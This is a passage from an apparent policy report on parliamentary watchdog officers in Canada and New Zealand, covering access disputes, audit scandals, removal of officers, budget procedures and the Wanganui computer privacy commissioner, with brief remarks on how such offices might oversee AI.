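In February 1981 Petro-Canada, a state-owned oil company, agreed to buy Petrofina Canada from its Belgian parent. Parliament authorised up to $1.7 billion for the purchase in March, after the companies had announced the terms, and the money came from a special levy on oil and gas. Kenneth Dye, who became Auditor General that year, wanted to know whether the country had paid a sensible price, so he needed to see how Petro-Canada had valued the shares and what ministers had known when they approved the deal.

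He spent two years asking. The Federal Court's *Auditor General of Canada v. Minister of Energy, Mines and Resources* (1985) sets out the sequence:

1. From March 1982 Dye sought information from the two departments involved and from Petro-Canada. He did not get what he needed, and he noted in his annual reports for 1982, 1983 and 1984 that he could not tell whether the government had shown due regard for economy and efficiency.
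2. In March 1984 he made a formal written request to Petro-Canada under the Auditor General Act. The company refused.
3. He reported the refusal to the cabinet, which had the power to order the company to comply. It replied with an order that gave no such direction.
4. He wrote to the Prime Minister, who answered that the material consisted of cabinet confidences, the secret papers and discussions of ministers.

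Dye then sued. The Liberals lost office in September 1984, but the Conservatives who replaced them defended the refusal up to the Supreme Court. They relied partly on a convention that one government does not disclose another's cabinet papers.

The first judge to hear the case, James Jerome, ruled for Dye. Jerome had been Speaker of the House of Commons in the 1970s. The Act gave the auditor "free access" to information relating to his responsibilities unless another statute expressly provided otherwise, and Jerome found that none did. Parliament had written exceptions for cabinet secrets into several other laws but not this one, and he concluded that the omission was deliberate. He added that if he had needed to weigh the scrutiny of public spending against cabinet secrecy, he would have favoured scrutiny.

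The government had also argued that a servant of Parliament should take his complaint to Parliament instead of a court. Jerome thought this pointless. The cabinet had refused the papers, and its party had a majority in the House, so the House would predictably reject the complaint.

In January 1987 a majority of the Federal Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Canada (Auditor General) v. Canada (Minister of Energy, Mines and Resources)* (1987), because the information fell outside the responsibilities for which the Act gave access. Dye appealed. The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed his appeal on 10 August 1989 and ordered him to pay costs, according to its docket for *Auditor General of Canada v. Minister of Energy Mines and Resources*.

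The Supreme Court reasoned differently from the appeal judges. Chief Justice Brian Dickson, writing for the court, focused on who should enforce the auditor's right to information. The Act requires the Auditor General to report every year whether he received all the information he requested. Dickson read this as the remedy Parliament had chosen for its own servant. If a department withheld papers, the auditor could tell the House, which could decide whether to pursue the matter. In his view, a court that intervened would be taking over a dispute that Parliament had kept for itself.

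On Jerome's point about the majority, Dickson accepted that a cabinet might in practice dictate the House's response, but held that judges could not take account of this, because in law the majority's position is the House's position.

This is hard to fault as an account of parliamentary sovereignty, but it offers almost no protection when one party has a majority, because the ministers who refused the documents lead the members who must decide whether to insist on them. Dye had already tried the court's remedy before he sued. He had told the House about the problem in his reports for 1982 and 1983, and the House had not obtained the papers for him. The remedy is stronger under a minority government, because the opposition parties can outvote the government.

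### Access after 1989

The judgment did not decide whether cabinet secrecy overrides the auditor's right of access, and officials have since given opposite answers. Michael Wernick, who headed the civil service as Clerk of the Privy Council, told members in testimony on openparliament.ca that the Supreme Court had been "very clear" that the auditor has no unconditional access. That goes further than the ruling, which denied the auditor a remedy in court but did not settle the extent of the right. At another hearing, also on openparliament.ca, an official from the audit office maintained that the Act gives the office access to everything it needs for an audit, including cabinet confidences.

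In practice, the Auditor General and the government negotiate over access to cabinet documents. Sheila Fraser, Auditor General from 2001 to 2011, said in evidence published on openparliament.ca that a 1985 agreement listed the kinds of cabinet document her office would receive. The cabinet put the agreement into effect through an order in council, which is a formal cabinet decision. The arrangement worked until her staff audited large computer projects and asked for the Treasury Board Secretariat's analysis of them. A later audit needed Department of Finance papers that the existing orders did not cover, and the cabinet issued a new order.

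Outright refusals have been rare. When members asked Fraser in December 2006, she could recall only one, over Petro-Canada (openparliament.ca, 2006). There had been at least one other, when Dye was denied information he needed to audit ministers' travel expenses. The *1989 Report of the Auditor General of Canada* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 1989) devotes a chapter to it. Canadian auditors generally get their documents, but for the most sensitive ones they depend on an order that the cabinet issues and can change.

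Those are often the most important documents for secret or politically risky projects. A cabinet paper may show what ministers knew about the dangers, while an ordinary file shows what a department bought. The rule on state companies also remains in force. If a Crown corporation that the Auditor General does not audit refuses a request for information, the cabinet decides whether it must answer. A government that housed a frontier AI project in such a company could therefore decide how much the auditor learned.

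### The sponsorship audits

The sponsorship programme began after the 1995 referendum, in which Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for independence. Jean Chrétien's Liberal government wanted to make the federal government more visible there, so it paid to display the Canadian flag and federal logos at sports and cultural events. Private communications agencies handled the money for the Department of Public Works.

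After newspaper stories about missing reports, the responsible minister asked Fraser to examine three contracts with one of these agencies, worth $1.6 million in all. In May 2002 Fraser announced that officials had broken "just about every rule in the book" and referred the matter to the police. She then began an audit of the whole programme.

That audit found that the government had spent about $250 million between 1997 and 2003, more than $100 million of it on the agencies' fees and commissions. Some agencies had done little more than pass a cheque from the department to another federal body. Officials had kept poor records, and sometimes none, of why they chose an agency or what it did for the money.

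The report was ready in November 2003. But Chrétien was about to retire, and Parliament prorogued that month, so the House did not receive it until 10 February 2004. By then Paul Martin was prime minister and had already cancelled the programme. He set up a public inquiry under a judge, John Gomery.

The political damage began in June 2004, when the Liberals lost their majority in an election. Gomery's hearings then ran on television for months. His first report, in November 2005, described kickbacks from agencies to the Quebec wing of the Liberal Party but cleared Martin of blame. The opposition parties defeated Martin's government in a confidence vote later that month, and the Conservatives won the election in January 2006. Courts convicted several agency executives and Chuck Guité, the official who had run the programme.

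No other Canadian audit has had effects comparable to those of Fraser's, but her audit did not produce them alone. Her staff could read the department's files but had no mandate to audit the agencies' own books, so they could not trace the money to the party. Gomery was able to because he could summon private citizens and question them under oath about their own dealings. The vote that removed Martin succeeded only because the previous election had left his government without a majority.

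The affair also raised an awkward question about the House, which had voted the money every year. Dobell and Ulrich asked in *Parliament and Financial Accountability*, a study for Gomery's inquiry, whether members could have identified the misuse promptly and exposed it themselves. The first full account came from an auditor who arrived after most of the money had gone.

### George Radwanski and the policing of officers

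George Radwanski, a former newspaper editor, became Privacy Commissioner, another officer of Parliament, in 2000. He became known for fiercely criticising the government's surveillance plans after the attacks of September 2001. In 2003, while Fraser was auditing the sponsorship programme, the Commons committee on government operations began investigating Radwanski's spending on travel and restaurant meals and his treatment of staff. He resigned that June.

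The committee later found that he had falsified expense statements to mislead it. According to the Public Policy Forum, he was the first person in 90 years whom Parliament found in contempt. Fraser audited his office and reported lavish spending and a workforce that lived in fear of him. Prosecutors charged him with fraud and breach of trust, but a court acquitted him of both in 2009.

Radwanski, like Sir John Bourn in Britain, ran an organisation in which nobody below him could easily refuse his expenses. But he had also antagonised the government, as Bourn had not, so people would have suspected revenge if ministers had dismissed him. That suspicion never became widespread, because an all-party committee investigated him and the Auditor General confirmed much of what it found. Parliament's role in removal protects officers from ministers, and here it also allowed members to force one out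 without discrediting the office.

The other case, less conspicuous and in some ways worse, was that of Christiane Ouimet, the first Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, who was supposed to protect civil servants who reported wrongdoing. In three years her office received more than 200 disclosures and complaints and found wrongdoing in none. She resigned in 2010. Fraser then reported that Ouimet had bullied her own staff and had failed to investigate cases properly. An officer's inaction is harder to detect than overspending, which leaves receipts, and it can go unnoticed for years, particularly if no committee reads the reports closely.

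### Are the agents too powerful?

People have argued about how far these officers may go almost since the first one was appointed. Bell recounts that in 1879 a deputy minister wrote to the Auditor General, John Lorne McDougall, that he could check whether Parliament had voted the money but not whether the government had the legal right to do what the money paid for. McDougall thought this too narrow. He published the letter with his reply, and when Parliament did not object, he carried on.

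Modern critics think too many officers have followed his example. The political scientist David Smith wrote in 2004 that the agents had gone from Parliament's servants to its masters. Megan Furi, in a 2002 thesis that Bell discusses, called their work an affront to the principle of responsible government, under which ministers answer only to elected members. Chaplin argues more carefully that every other holder of public power in Canada belongs to the legislature, the executive or the courts, and answers through one of them. The officers do not fit properly into any of the three, so in her view it is unclear what entitles them to their authority.

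The Public Policy Forum interviewed 20 people, including current and former officers of parliament, officials and politicians, and let them speak anonymously. Some former officials accused the officers of looking for "gotcha" moments to embarrass departments, and several asked who audits the auditors. The federal Treasury Board Secretariat and three provinces paid for the study, but the Forum kept editorial control, and its conclusions were unflattering to the funders.

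Chaplin suggests in reply that the officers can draw legitimacy from the values they protect, such as honesty and openness, and from broad public support for those values. The idea is attractive, but it would justify almost any popular watchdog, including a bad one. Bell's answer, that the officers have only influence and the House keeps the power, seems sounder. The Petro-Canada case supports it, because the Auditor General could not obtain the papers on a $1.7 billion purchase.

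The complaint that nobody checks the officers' own performance has more merit. In 2011, after Ouimet's resignation, seven of them sent members a joint letter defending the system. They listed the checks on their offices, which include internal audits, yearly audits by the Auditor General and reviews of their hiring. But they also asked for regular "accountability sessions" with committees, a more rigorous appointment process and the continuation of the funding panel, and Parliament ignored most of these requests.

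The officers asked for more supervision and did not get it. The Auditor General has the Public Accounts Committee, which has an opposition chair and takes her reports seriously. The Commissioner of Official Languages has a committee in each house. Several other officers have no committee that regularly deals with them, and one former officer told the Forum that Parliament never examines some reports at all. Politicians' interest also depends on whether they are in opposition or government. Another former officer said that an opposition member sees the Information Commissioner as Joan of Arc and, once in government, as a Salem witch. A former legislator admitted that when a scandal forces a government to create an office, "you want to give them the least amount of power possible".

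A government can also put a new watchdog under a minister, as the federal government proposed in 2022 for an AI and Data Commissioner. Some provincial governments have abolished existing officers or taken away their independence.

The audit office has arranged for outside auditors to review it in 2029. It also plans to publish its first annual report on whether departments have carried out its recommendations. By its own count, as of 2024–25, departments had implemented 88 per cent of the recommendations from its performance audits and examinations of state companies within three years.

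### The Parliamentary Budget Officer

The Parliamentary Budget Officer, the newest of the nine, began as an employee of the Library of Parliament. Kevin Page took up the post in 2008 and soon fell out with the government over his cost estimates for the war in Afghanistan and new fighter jets. When departments would not give him details of planned spending cuts, he asked the Federal Court to rule on whether he was entitled to them. In 2013 the court dismissed the case as hypothetical.

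Page and his successor lobbied for full independence, and in 2017 Parliament made the Budget Officer an agent in his own right. The first draft of the law would have required the Speakers to approve his yearly work plan, but the government dropped that requirement after critics objected. The final version gives the officer a right to departmental information, except cabinet confidences. If a department refuses, the officer can notify the Speakers or a committee, which is much the same remedy that Dickson had left to the Auditor General in 1989.

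Yves Giroux finished his seven-year term as Parliamentary Budget Officer in September 2025 with no permanent successor. The law lets the cabinet fill a vacancy for up to six months without a vote in either house, and the cabinet chose Jason Jacques, a senior official in the office. This is a weak point in the appointment rules, because an interim officer who wants the permanent job has a strong reason to be lenient with the ministers who will pick the nominee.

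Within weeks of taking office, Jacques warned members that the federal finances were on an unsustainable path, and he projected a deficit of $68.5 billion for 2025–26. In its own budget that November, the government projected $78.3 billion. Jacques's interim term could run only until early March 2026, and both houses must approve any permanent appointment.

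## New Zealand: rules for creating officers and a committee to fund them

New Zealand has three officers of Parliament, a third as many as Canada. They are the Ombudsman, the Controller and Auditor-General, and a commissioner for the environment. In 1989 a select committee, a group of members that examines a subject for the House, drew up five criteria for creating an officer. The House then set up a permanent committee, chaired by the Speaker, which now recommends whom to appoint and how much money their offices receive. This limits ministers' control over the officers' budgets. Parliament has done less well at choosing and supervising the officers, and two Auditors-General have resigned since 1994 over allegations about their conduct.

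### The inquiry of 1989

Parliament had created officers in 1962, 1976 and 1987, each by a separate statute and with no general rule about which offices should qualify. In 1988 it decided to examine their status, and the Finance and Expenditure Committee took up the inquiry. David McGee, then Clerk of the House, told the committee that the idea had developed ad hoc. He feared that without criteria Parliament might give the title to unsuitable offices and damage or destroy the title's prestige, The Press reported in *Watchdogs look at top job* (1989). The committee agreed that the officers had been created piecemeal. Ferguson found no sign that anyone had previously thought systematically about what the status meant.

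The officers' more practical worry was money, because although a permanent law guaranteed their salaries, the cabinet and the Treasury set their running costs much as they did a department's. An editorial in the same newspaper, *Constitutional watchdogs* (1989), warned that a watchdog could be "starved into silence". The Treasury also wanted to stop the Auditor-General from examining state-owned companies and commenting on the merits of policies. Ruth Richardson, the opposition's finance spokeswoman, objected that taxpayers owned those companies and deserved the protection of an audit.

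Beattie (2006), in *Officers of Parliament – the New Zealand model*, lists the five criteria that came out of the inquiry:

1. An officer must exist only to check the arbitrary use of power by the executive. The committee saw this as part of Parliament's own duty to hold the executive to account.
2. An officer may do only work that the House could do itself if it wished. Ferguson connects this rule with funding, since the House can judge how much of its own work it wants done but is badly placed to judge the needs of other agencies.
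3. Parliament should create officers only rarely. A title that many offices held would lose the prestige that McGee wanted to protect.
4. The House should review from time to time whether each office still deserves the status. Earlier parliaments had conferred it without much thought, and an office's work can change. Parliament abolished one of the original three, the commissioner for a state computer at Wanganui, in 1993.
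5. Each officer should have a separate Act devoted mainly to that office. The committee had chosen not to give all the officers identical powers, which Ferguson thinks explains this rule.

The second criterion excludes the most candidates. Members can already question a department about the software it uses, so an officer who inspected the government's own AI would probably meet it. A regulator that licensed private AI companies would probably fail, because the House does not license companies. The criteria are not law, so a government with a majority could pass a bill that ignored them. However, the cabinet of the day endorsed a rule that ministers should consult the new committee before anyone drafted a bill to create an officer.

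In 1989 all the existing officers of Parliament asked Parliament to give the Auditor-General the same status they had, but Parliament did not do so until the *Public Audit Act 2001*.

### Who sits on the committee

The original plan was for the Officers of Parliament Committee to consist of the Speaker and three members from each side of the House. In 1996 New Zealand adopted proportional representation, which brought more parties into Parliament and made single-party majorities rare. Every party in the House may now have a seat on the committee. A party that does not take one can still ask to attend for a particular item, but cannot vote.

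In 2015 the Officers of Parliament Committee's *Inquiry into the appointment of an Ombudsman and Chief Ombudsman* listed seven committee members. Two, including the Speaker, came from the governing National Party, and a third came from a small party that supported the government. By contrast, the government held a majority on the British Speaker's committee that declined to reappoint Sir John Holmes.

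Ministers used to lead the search for new officers. Beattie recounts that the Department of Justice twice advertised for an Ombudsman without consulting the Speaker or the Chief Ombudsman, and once announced where the new appointee would work. The House responded by giving the committee the job of recommending appointments. Under procedures adopted in 2002, the Speaker consults every party and invites the relevant minister, or a substitute, to take part. A recruitment consultant advertises the post and helps draw up a shortlist. A subcommittee of five or six members then interviews the candidates and must agree unanimously on one. The full committee must also agree before the House votes and the Governor-General makes the appointment.

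The only exception to unanimity is that the Speaker can let a name go forward if the government and most other parties support it, only a small minority objects, and further talks would be unreasonable. No Speaker had needed this exception under proportional representation up to 2006, although two appointments had come close to deadlock. In one, government and opposition members disagreed over an Ombudsman, and the subcommittee adjourned for two days before settling on a candidate. In the other, an opposition member strongly opposed the choice of Deputy Auditor-General but let the name go forward without a vote, then took no further part.

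The rule gives the opposition more power than it has in Canada, where a prime minister can consult the other parties and then ignore them. It also makes every party share responsibility for a bad appointment, so none gains much by exposing it.

### From request to appropriation

The Auditor-General's budget takes about half a year to settle. Beattie and Ferguson describe the steps:

1. Around November the Minister of Finance opens the process by asking the officers for estimates, which they send directly to the committee.
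2. The Auditor-General makes a detailed bid early in the new year, and the committee takes evidence on it in private.
3. The Treasury advises the committee on whether the bid is reasonable and what limits the cabinet has set for that year's budget.
4. The committee recommends a sum to the House.
5. The House votes on an address asking the Governor-General to include that sum in the Appropriation Bill, the law that authorises the year's spending.
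6. The government puts the sum in the bill, and the House passes it with the rest of the budget.

The Minister of Finance therefore starts the process but has no authority to cut the bid. For budget purposes the law treats the Speaker as the minister responsible for the auditor, whereas in Canada the Minister of Finance has that role. Ferguson reports that the House always follows the committee and that by convention the government includes in its budget whatever the House has asked for.

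In May 2026 the House dealt with the officers' estimates in five minutes. Collins, in *The Constitutional Shift You May Have Missed This Week*, considers the motion notable because it also covered Parliament's own two agencies for the first time, after the Parliament Act 2025 moved them to the officers' process. Before that, the government decided how much money Parliament had to scrutinise the government. The Clerk, David Wilson, had warned members that his staff could not handle several bills at once if each attracted a great many public submissions.

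*The Estimates of Appropriations 2025/26* (New Zealand Treasury) put the auditor's total budget for that year at NZ$172.8 million, which supplementary estimates later raised to $184.6 million. Just over $143 million of the original total was for audits, and the audited bodies pay for nearly all of that through fees. About $23 million more was for performance audits, inquiries and advice to Parliament (New Zealand Treasury, *Vote Audit*), and a government that wanted less criticism from the auditor would have most reason to cut this smaller part.

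Members of parliament can still keep officers short of money when ministers no longer set the budgets. In the 1990s the committee refused requests for extra funds from the Ombudsman and the environment commissioner. Sir Brian Elwood, who retired as Chief Ombudsman in 2003, wrote that an underfunded office "risks becoming part of a problem" between citizens and government. Ferguson reports that relations had improved by 2010, partly because the officers had become better at explaining what their work cost. But the committee hears the Treasury's view of each bid, and its government members know what the cabinet wants to spend.

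### Terms, removal and access

Grant Taylor became Auditor-General in 2025. The Public Audit Act limits an Auditor-General to one term of up to seven years, although one whose term has expired stays until a successor takes office. An independent authority sets the salary. It cannot be reduced during the term and does not need a yearly vote.

The Governor-General can remove the auditor only after an address from the House, and only for disability that affects the work, bankruptcy, neglect of duty or misconduct. New Zealand has no upper house, so a single vote is enough. The British Act requires votes in both houses but lists no grounds for removal. When Parliament is not in session, the cabinet can suspend the auditor on the same four grounds, but the suspension lapses two months after the next session begins.

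John Allen is the Chief Ombudsman. McGee explains in *Ombudsmen and officers of Parliament* that an Ombudsman usually serves five years and may be reappointed, and that removal also requires a resolution of Parliament. Reappointment is the weak point, as Ferguson records that in the early 1990s the House refused an Ombudsman a second term because the government disagreed with recommendations in one of the Ombudsman's reports. *New Zealand's Ombudsmen Legislation* (Chen, 2010) recommended a single fixed term, like the auditor's.

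Allen has been reorganising his office. Breaking Views' *Constitutional change affects funding of Parliament* (2026) reports that he planned to keep five permanent finance staff and bring in an accountancy firm to support them, and that the public servants' union called the office to mediation over the lost jobs. The office had $53.2 million for 2025/26.

The New Zealand auditor has stronger powers of access than the British or Canadian one. The Act lets the auditor demand documents from any person, question people under oath and enter a public body's premises. People must comply even if another statute binds them to secrecy. With a judge's warrant, the auditor can also search private premises, or inspect a private bank account where there is reason to suspect that someone has wrongly paid public money into it. These powers would have helped Sheila Fraser, who could not audit the Canadian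 sponsorship agencies' own books. The maximum fines for obstruction are small, at $2,000 for a person and $5,000 for an organisation.

The auditor's remit covers the intelligence agencies and, with narrow exceptions, any company that public bodies control. If the state took over an AI developer, the auditor would gain access without a minister's order, which the British auditor might need. However, as in Britain, a performance audit must take the government's policy as given.

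The drafting of the 2001 Act involved a long argument over who should direct the auditor's work. The Treasury thought it unacceptable that nobody could, and wanted Parliament to have that power. Under the final Act, the auditor still decides what goes into the plan, but must show the House a draft each year and disclose any changes to priorities that members requested and the auditor did not make.

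### The Controller: stopping the money

New Zealand's auditor, like Britain's, must also ensure that the government spends only what Parliament has approved. In 1989 the Audit Office, in its role as Controller, countersigned a cheque each day before the government could draw its money, and had to refuse if Parliament had not authorised the spending.

The Controller now checks spending mostly after it has happened. The Treasury sends the Controller detailed spending figures every month, and auditors look for unauthorised spending during their annual audits of departments. Spending is unlawful if it exceeds the approved sum, falls outside the approved purpose or happens in the wrong period. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Parliamentary authority for public expenditure* describes two powers for dealing with unlawful spending. The Controller can direct the responsible minister to report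 to the House, and can stop payments from a government bank account if the money might be spent unlawfully or without authority.

The office would normally try to settle the matter with the department before stopping any payment. *The Controller function* explains that the Controller can stop payments to a department that is not doing enough to correct an error, but it gives no example of a Controller doing so. It is therefore unclear how often Controllers have used the power, and its main value may be as a threat. A breach usually leads to publicity, because the office reports to Parliament on how much the government spent without authority and why.

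The best-known dispute over unlawful spending began after the 2005 election, when the Auditor-General, Kevin Brady, found that most parties, especially the governing Labour Party, had used parliamentary funds for election advertising. McGee recounts that politicians pressed Brady to change his findings and that he refused. Labour repaid the money it had spent on its "pledge card", but Parliament also passed an Act in 2006 that made the spending lawful retrospectively. A Controller's power to hold a government to what Parliament has authorised is therefore limited, because a majority can widen the authority later.

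The Controller's power, like the British Comptroller's, covers only the legality of spending, so the Controller could not cut off a dangerous AI programme that Parliament had funded.

### Jeff Chapman

Jeffrey Chapman joined the Audit Office in 1956 and rose to be deputy. He also ran the Accident Compensation Corporation, the state's accident insurer. He became Auditor-General in 1992 and resigned in 1994 amid allegations of fraud. Pearson (1994) reported for TVNZ that the Serious Fraud Office served a warrant that November for information about his time at the insurer.

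In 1997 the High Court sentenced Chapman to six months in prison. The Crown argued that this was "manifestly inadequate", and the Court of Appeal tripled the sentence. Chapman had ten fraud convictions, and he had only recently finished a term as president of the accountants' professional society when the court convicted him, according to the NZ Herald's *Accountants' society fine not fair says Chapman*. The society struck him off.

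Chapman was not an officer of Parliament, because the Auditor-General did not become one until 2001. But the Governor-General already needed Parliament's agreement to appoint or remove an Auditor-General. These rules protect an auditor from ministers but don't establish whether the auditor is honest. Chapman's long career in the office probably made him look like a safe choice.

The present law requires the House to appoint an outside auditor every year to examine the Auditor-General's accounts. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if members read the auditor's reports. In 2005, Beattie reports, the Officers of Parliament Committee noticed that it had not seen any reports from the outside auditor during that Parliament. The committee responsible for reviewing the office had not fully reviewed it for two years. Even a diligent outside auditor would have looked only at the Audit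 Office's books, but some of what investigators wanted to know about Chapman concerned an earlier job.

### Martin Matthews

Martin Matthews was head of the Ministry of Transport when one of his managers, Joanne Harrison, stole about $725,000 through invoices from companies that did not exist. His staff had been raising concerns about her since 2013. He referred her to the Serious Fraud Office in 2016, after a tip-off from outside the ministry.

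Members approved Matthews as Auditor-General that November. The Spinoff reported they had relied on the Serious Fraud Office's opinion that his behaviour was "exemplary". RNZ, the public broadcaster, later quoted its head as saying she had meant only his behaviour after the tip-off. Matthews took up the post on 1 February 2017. Documents about the earlier warnings came out after Harrison was convicted that month.

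In May the committee asked Sir Maarten Wevers, a senior public servant, to review whether Matthews was fit for the job. Matthews stood aside, and his deputy took over with the same legal powers. The review was due to take two weeks but lasted until August. RNZ (2017) reported that Matthews then received a deadline to resign or face a vote of no confidence in the House. He resigned on 3 August, six months after starting.

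The committee refused to publish the report. The Spinoff reported that the Speaker, David Carter, said the affair had been "transparent enough for me". The Otago Daily Times reported that Winston Peters, whose New Zealand First party had a seat on the committee, accused the committee of covering up its mistake in approving Matthews.

In the report, which became public later, Wevers found Matthews "unsuitable" and thought he should have detected the fraud sooner. Police in the Australian state of Victoria had emailed the ministry to ask about Harrison in connection with a fraud. When Matthews asked her about it, she reportedly replied that the police must mean someone else, and he did not pursue it. Matthews told Wevers that he did not recall receiving the email.

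In December 2019 Matthews petitioned Parliament for an independent inquiry and compensation. He told reporters that members had "held a gun to his head" and had threatened to declare him disabled, which he was not (RNZ, *Former Auditor-General Martin Matthews seeks redress over resignation*, 2019). If so, they were threatening to use one of the four lawful grounds for removal. Poor judgment in a previous job is not obviously another, and the Act does not mention votes of no confidence. His lawyer, Mary Scholtens, argued that the committee had acted on unproven allegations before completing a fair process. She also told members that it had not followed the Solicitor-General's directions on fairness (Evans, *Auditor-General sacking didn't follow Crown advice*).

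At a hearing in February 2020, Carter said the committee had withheld the report because one member had heard from friends of Matthews that his mental health was fragile. Scholtens asked why nobody had raised this with Matthews's lawyers, when he had been asking for the opposite (RNZ, *Petition hearing*, 2020).

Wevers's evidence gives good reason to think that Matthews was the wrong choice, and neither side suggested that members wanted to punish him for an audit. But his quiet resignation spared the committee a public debate about how badly it had vetted him, and spared the House from having to prove one of the legal grounds for removal. Members could put the same pressure on an auditor who, like Brady, had angered all the parties.

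Most New Zealand employees who believe their employer has forced them out can take a claim to an independent tribunal. Matthews told members he had been "treated illegally but without remedy". His petition went to the Officers of Parliament Committee, the body he was complaining about. Its chair by then was Trevor Mallard, whom Matthews had accused of helping to force him out.

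## New Zealand's parliamentary commissioners for a state computer and for the environment

Two of New Zealand's officers of Parliament have each overseen a single subject, as a parliamentary commissioner for AI would. The Wanganui Computer Centre Privacy Commissioner, first appointed in 1977, oversaw a database that the police, the courts and the transport ministry shared. Parliament abolished the post in 1993, when it passed a general privacy law. The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, first appointed in 1987, still exists, although the post fits the 1989 criteria for officers of Parliament poorly.

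### A police computer and its critics

The Wanganui computer, named after the city that housed it, was New Zealand's first centralised electronic database. According to NZHistory's *Wanganui Computer legislation enacted*, it held every vehicle registration, driver's licence and firearms licence in the country, and every traffic and criminal conviction. Officials could look these up from hundreds of terminals in police stations, courts and transport offices. Allan McCready, the Minister of Police, called it "probably the most significant crime-fighting weapon" the country had ever had.

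Civil libertarians compared the state computer to something from George Orwell's *1984*. They worried about how much the state could learn about a person once its agencies pooled their records. In November 1982 Neil Roberts, a 22-year-old anarchist, died when his gelignite bomb exploded at the centre's entrance. New Zealand Geographic's *A bomb for ‘Big Brother’* reports that the blast did not hurt any staff or damage the computer.

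The government had tried to calm such fears before the system started. Its 1976 programme, printed in the New Zealand Gazette's *Government Policy Statements*, promised a completely separate computer, strict controls on its use and a privacy commissioner with "wide powers to inspect the system". The Act passed that September also created a policy committee to set the centre's privacy rules. A judge or former judge sat on it, but so did the heads of the departments that used the computer.

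The Governor-General appointed the commissioner on the recommendation of the House. The first, George Laking, was already an Ombudsman, according to a notice in the New Zealand Gazette's *Government Appointments and Land Declarations* (1977). He therefore knew how to investigate officials, but he also had another job. He said in The Press's *Computor-data queries* (1977) that he answered to Parliament, but that the policy committee had the main responsibility for keeping the centre within the law. His own task was to protect individuals by investigating complaints and giving people copies of their records.

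### What the commissioner could see and order

Laking began his first inquiry on his own initiative, after an operator at the centre looked up records without permission in January 1977. The police found out when they searched the man's flat for drugs. *Police computer trap ‘probably illegal now’*, a newspaper story in the National Library's Papers Past archive, reports Laking's findings. The centre's master terminals were in an unlocked room that was often empty at night, and nobody systematically checked the log of who had used them. The police had planted fictitious records to trap the operator, and Laking doubted that the new Act allowed this.

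He also told Parliament that the Act gave him no power to demand information or take evidence on oath. His inquiry had succeeded only because everyone he wanted to interview agreed to talk.

Parliament fixed both problems within five months. The *Wanganui Computer Centre Amendment Act 1977* let the police plant false data to detect misuse if the Commissioner of Police authorised it and told the privacy commissioner at once. It also let the privacy commissioner demand documents from anyone and question officials under oath, and made obstruction an offence with a fine of up to $500.

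The new powers had large exceptions. The commissioner could not ask about the policy committee's deliberations, and needed the Attorney-General's approval to question most outsiders under oath. The Attorney-General could also block any request by certifying that an answer might prejudice the investigation or detection of offences. Because the computer existed for law enforcement, an Attorney-General could have used that ground to block many requests.

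Later amendments added to the commissioner's powers. The *Wanganui Computer Centre Amendment Act 1986* let the commissioner order the removal of a marker about a person's detention in hospital. The *Wanganui Computer Centre Amendment Act 1989* provided for an inspection and audit of the centre "at any time", covering its machines, terminals and operating procedures. This went further than the right to read documents, which is all that most officers of parliament have.

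But the 1989 Act also gave the commissioner a seat on the policy committee. He could now argue for better rules, but would then have to judge a centre following rules he had helped make.

### What the commissioners found

Most people who asked for their records learned that the computer held very little about them. In the year to March 1978, Laking received 1,481 applications. About two-thirds turned up only a driver's licence or a vehicle registration, and another fifth turned up nothing. Papers Past's *Many overestimate computer’s scope* reports that many letter-writers believed the computer held information about their tax, welfare payments or gall bladders. Laking also received 31 complaints about wrong entries. He upheld 12 in full and six in part, and the departments corrected the records.

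This work was useful, and it probably reassured people more than a minister could have. However, the police files on wanted persons and on criminals' methods were closed to citizens' inquiries, according to *The “Act”* (The Press, 1980), so people could not check the entries most likely to harm them.

Laking had more trouble when a complaint concerned the police. In his last report he wrote that they had not co-operated over an allegation that an officer had passed information from the computer to an outsider. Laking thought the police should not investigate the allegation, but his temporary successor, R. A. McGechan, agreed to let them investigate first. McGechan insisted in *Computer leak inquiry ‘not just abandoned’* (Papers Past) that he would see the results and could still open his own inquiry. The Press (1978) reported that he was a practising barrister who had come to the post from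 the centre's policy committee. Parliament had strengthened the commissioner's legal powers only six months earlier, so the change of approach had more to do with who held the post than with the law.

The most substantial inquiry came in 1986, after a retired police sergeant alleged that officers often misused the computer, for example to find the names of women they had seen in cars. Paul Molineaux, by then the commissioner, interviewed a sample of police staff in confidence. According to Freeth, in *‘Some private computer-use’*, Molineaux concluded that some officers occasionally used the computer privately, but he found no evidence of criminal purposes. The police had disciplined ten people for misuse in five years and prosecuted none of those who had disclosed information.

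Molineaux admitted that he could not tell how common the misuse was. Officers had a reason to play it down, and the sergeant who made the allegation did not want to take part. Molineaux recommended better training, magnetic identity cards for users and a prison sentence of up to two years for unofficial use. The Commissioner of Police supported the new offence but thought the cards were not viable. The cards would have made it harder for an officer to hide misuse by using a colleague's code, as a traffic officer had done a few years earlier, according to Papers Past's *Computer data leaks reported*.

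### Why the post disappeared

The 1976 Act protected privacy mainly by isolating one machine, which became impractical as computers spread. In 1987 the centre's manager, Doug Hornsby, said the centre was probably breaking the ban on links with other computers, because its data now travelled through the Post Office's computerised switches. He complained in *Computer centre may be working in breach of act* (Papers Past) that the law also stopped departments from using a $5 million network of terminals for ordinary administration. An amendment was waiting for time in Parliament.

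The amendment came in 1989 and let the departments use the computer freely for anything other than law enforcement information. It also confined inquiries begun on the commissioner's own initiative to law enforcement information, so this part of the remit did not grow with the computer's uses.

The commissioner's powers covered only one computer. In 1980 Geoffrey Palmer, an opposition member who later became prime minister, told the House that numerous other computers, government and private, held personal information with quite inadequate legal protection (his speech is in Papers Past's *Protection of privacy queried*).

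The Privacy Act 1993 created a single Privacy Commissioner for government and business. The new office took over functions from the Wanganui commissioner, the Ombudsmen, the Human Rights Commission and the Information Authority. It became a Crown entity, a public body at arm's length from ministers, and the Minister of Justice recommended whom to appoint. A select committee considered the commissioner's status and left it as the government had drafted it. The 1989 criteria may explain why. Under them, an officer of Parliament should do only what the House could do itself, and the House does not police the customer files of private companies.

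*Necessary and desirable* (Stewart 1997) presents the new commissioner's own review of the Act. The commissioner did not feel less independent for reporting to a minister, but he objected that the Ministry of Justice argued for his budget in his absence while seeking funds for its own projects. He had carried out no audits. More than 1,000 new complaints a year left him no staff to spare for them, and he could audit an agency only at its request, and none had asked.

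He particularly missed the audits once done for the Wanganui policy committee and copied to the Wanganui commissioner, because they could assure the public that secret work was "above board". The merger extended protection to far more computers but ended regular inspection of the one that had caused the most alarm. The Wanganui centre stayed open until 1995, two years after its commissioner's post ended.

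### The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment

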